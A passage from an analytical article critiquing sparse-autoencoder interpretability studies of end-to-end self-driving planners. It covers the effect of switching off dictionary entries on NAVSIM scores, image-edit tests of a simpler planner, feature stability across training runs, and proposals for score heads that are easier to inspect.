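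The finding may not apply to other planners. *Driving on Registers* (2026) shows a NAVSIM planner whose scoring attention concentrates on the rear camera while the car crosses a junction with traffic lights. However, attention to a camera view does not prove that the planner uses it, and the rear camera is an unlikely source of information about traffic lights.

### Switching three entries off

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS. They found that entry 177 had a negative influence on several heads and that entries 59 and 71 correlated closely with it, so they set all three to zero in every scene. The original planner's driving score was 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder reduced it to 0.497, and setting the three entries to zero raised it to 0.593. The table shows the components of the score with the autoencoder in place.

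| | All entries active | Three switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Progress fell by 16%, yet the total rose, because of how NAVSIM combines the parts. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) gives the formula for the benchmark's first version:

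$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. A trajectory that leaves the road scores 0 even with full progress, while one with half the progress and full marks otherwise scores $(2.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.79$. The extended score that Motzkus and Bernhard used also multiplies in driving direction and traffic lights, so it too favors cautious trajectories.

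So the planner may simply have become more cautious, which engineers can achieve without a dictionary. In *Driving on Registers*, changing the weights of the scores produced much shorter and less aggressive trajectories, which suited the harder scenes in NAVSIM's second version. The fair comparison would be against GTRS with the weight on its progress score reduced until progress falls to 0.538.

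The gain is also no larger than the differences between dictionaries with nothing switched off:

| TopK dictionary | Active at once | Variance explained | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 entries | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 entries | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 entries (chosen) | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 entries | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 entries | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

These scores range over 0.134, while the intervention raised the score by 0.096 over the unmodified dictionary and 0.069 over the original planner. The largest dictionary beat the original planner by 0.028 with no entry removed. Small changes to this layer that were not designed to improve the driving can therefore move the score by about as much as the intervention did. The range is not a margin of error for the gain, however, because Motzkus and Bernhard measured the gain within a single dictionary.

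The 256 entries form about 2.8 million groups of three. To settle the question, engineers could, as a control, switch off a few hundred random groups with similar activity and count how many raise the score by 0.096 or more. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report such a test.

They also don't describe a separate set of scenes for choosing the entries. They report the result on the NAVSIM evaluation dataset, and if they chose the three entries using the same scenes, the gain is probably too high. NAVSIM contains many moments from the same drive, so they held out whole drives in another test, where they predicted speed and navigation command from the entries. The intervention also needs held-out drives, so that the gain is measured on different drives from those used to choose the entries.

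Motzkus and Bernhard's planner may have been unusually easy to improve. Their version of GTRS had a drivable-area score of 0.746 before the intervention and 0.875 after it, while Li and colleagues report scores between 0.888 and 0.982 for individual GTRS models on a hard set of scenes. The two studies may have used different scenes and weights, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Motzkus and Bernhard also don't break down the original planner's score without the autoencoder, so it is unclear whether that planner already left the road so often.

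They describe the result as better closed-loop behaviour, but the modified planner did not drive. *CLOVER* (2026) explains that NAVSIM's second version is still an open-loop test, which approximates closed-loop driving by also scoring follow-up scenes prepared in advance.

Motzkus and Bernhard do not say what the three entries represent, although these features produced the study's largest practical effect. Without that information, an engineer cannot predict where the features' absence will do harm, for instance in a situation that the benchmark rarely contains.

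### A planner without labelled intermediate outputs

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a simpler planner to study. It receives a front camera image, four seconds of the car's own motion and a route command (left, right or straight). It combines these inputs into a single list of 384 numbers, which it uses to generate 50 sequences of acceleration and turning rate. It then converts the sequences into trajectories with equations of motion and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. Training used no human labels for lanes or objects, but it included an extra task of matching another network's depth estimates.

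On Waymo's benchmark of rare and difficult situations, it achieved a Rater Feedback Score of 7.765, compared with 7.688 for GTRS and 7.645 for the planner from *Driving on Registers*. It led in 6 of 11 kinds of scene. The researchers trained all three on the same 250,000 samples, but the other two come from different benchmarks and may not have performed as well as they could. The result at least shows that a planner without labelled intermediate outputs can compete in an open-loop test.

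Their autoencoder has 384 entries, of which 24 can be active at once. After excluding entries that are almost never active and one that is active in most scenes, Gagvani and colleagues linked entries that tend to be active together. Four clusters emerged:

| Entries | Typical scene |
|---|---|
| 64 | Straight on, slow or stopped |
| 36 | Left turn, slow |
| 34 | Straight on, fast |
| 27 | Right turn, slow |

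The most active cluster identified the route command correctly in 98.3% of scenes. But the command, like speed, is one of the planner's inputs, so the result shows that the network preserved what it received, as with the CarMaker models' yaw rate. The number of clusters depends on how strong a correlation must be to count as a link. A lower threshold merged nearly everything into one cluster, and a higher one gave six, although the four main clusters were still recognisable.

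To measure how much the entries depend on the camera image, the researchers ran 9,000 images with every combination of three commands and two histories of the car's own motion. The command and the history, including their interaction, explained most of the variation in the entries (67%). The image explained 14.3% by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

### Red lights painted into the picture

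The most informative test changed only the image. An object detector listed what was in a scene, a vision-language model proposed one suitable change, and an image editor made it. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 in which a green light was turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one example, the red light changed the planned trajectory from driving on to a full stop.

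For the entries that responded most to each edit, Gagvani and colleagues then compared how much the edit changed the entry's activation with how much the planner braked when the researchers increased that activation directly in other scenes. If an entry that responds to red lights is the reason the planner stops for them, the two measurements should agree.

The two measurements agreed in direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Their correlation was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other ($0.172^2 = 0.03$). The researchers call the alignment moderate, which overstates it. The edits may be part of the reason the alignment is low. In one failure, the editor added an oddly placed stop sign and also deleted parked cars, so a change in an entry need not come from the sign.

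Some entries did control the planner reliably. Increasing entry 137 made the planner brake harder in all 64 scenes tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. But this entry belongs to the cluster for fast driving straight on, so an engineer who named it after its cluster would not expect it to cause braking. Across all entries, the scenes in which an entry is active correctly predicted the direction of its effect on curvature only 40.3% of the time.

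A small added network also used the entries to correct the planner's scores, which reduced the average distance from the recorded path by 3.44%. The same network reduced it by 2.74% when it used the layer's original values, so most of the improvement did not need the dictionary.

### What a name given after training can support

Suppose a safety case states that "entry 191 detects vehicles ahead". Motzkus and Bernhard interpret entries mainly from the scenes that activate them most. If an entry is active in 1,000 scenes and the top ten all show a car in front, the other 990 may show something else. This method also leaves out scenes where a car is in front but the entry is inactive. To support the claim, engineers would still have to label scenes and measure precision and recall, as they would for a probe, although the dictionary saves them from having to guess which features exist.

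The name may also no longer apply after a new training run. In the invented two-number layer, $(2.2,\ 1.6)$ was the sum of 2.0 times "car ahead" and 1.0 times "red light". It is also the sum of 2.2 times "red light" and 1.6 times "left bend". Both descriptions use two entries and have no error, so the reconstruction loss is the same for both.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that language-model autoencoders with 131,000 entries shared about 30% of their features when they differed only in their random starting values. TopK autoencoders, the kind used in both driving studies, were more sensitive to the starting values than an older type. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur carry most of the information that matters for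 the model's predictions, while the unstable ones have little individual effect. Groups of unstable features also tend to span the same directions across training runs, even though the individual features differ.

The driving dictionaries are hundreds of times smaller than that one, so their stability may be higher or lower. Gagvani and colleagues used a single random seed, and Motzkus and Bernhard do not report training their chosen dictionary more than once. Checking stability takes little compute because the planner stays frozen. Engineers could train ten dictionaries and base an argument only on entries that recur in most of them. Retraining the planner itself, as a manufacturer would for a software update, changes the layer, so engineers would need to train a new dictionary and name its entries again.

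Manufacturers also have to decide whether to install the autoencoder in the car. If they do, it becomes part of the planner, and in GTRS it lowers the driving score by 0.027 even with no entries switched off. If they use it only in the laboratory, the evidence concerns a slightly different network from the one that drives the car. The chosen dictionary explains 99.5% of the layer's variance, but losing the remaining 0.5% is enough to lower the driving score.

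For these reasons, dictionaries are better suited to finding faults than to showing that there are none. The rear camera and the traffic-light correlation are leads that an engineer can follow up with ordinary tests, whose validity doesn't depend on the dictionary.

### Score heads that are easier to inspect

For planners that have not yet been trained, Motzkus and Bernhard also recommend giving each part of the driving score its own head, as in GTRS, rather than using a single overall score, as in iPad. Engineers can then trace each part to the entries that influence it.

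Separate heads also produce the scores that GTRS uses to choose its trajectory, whereas supervised side outputs such as an object list may have no effect on the plan. An engineer can take a recorded scene, calculate which of the 8,192 trajectories would hit the car ahead, and check whether the collision head scores them low. The labels define what each head's score means, so the meaning stays the same after retraining.

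Their second suggestion is about what the heads measure. GTRS's traffic-light head predicts compliance, so it gives the maximum score when there is no traffic light. If 960 of 1,000 scenes have no light, the ten highest-scoring scenes will probably be among them and reveal nothing about how the network recognises a red light. Tools that trace an output back to its causes have the same difficulty, because they work best when evidence raises the output.

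Motzkus and Bernhard therefore propose heads that score violations, and a later step that converts the scores to compliance. The highest scores would then come from trajectories that cross a red light. If "car ahead" entries raised the violation score on a road without lights, engineers would see the false correlation directly. Motzkus and Bernhard did not train such a planner. Compliance is 1 minus the violation score, so the change need not make the planner drive worse, but testing this would require training both versions.
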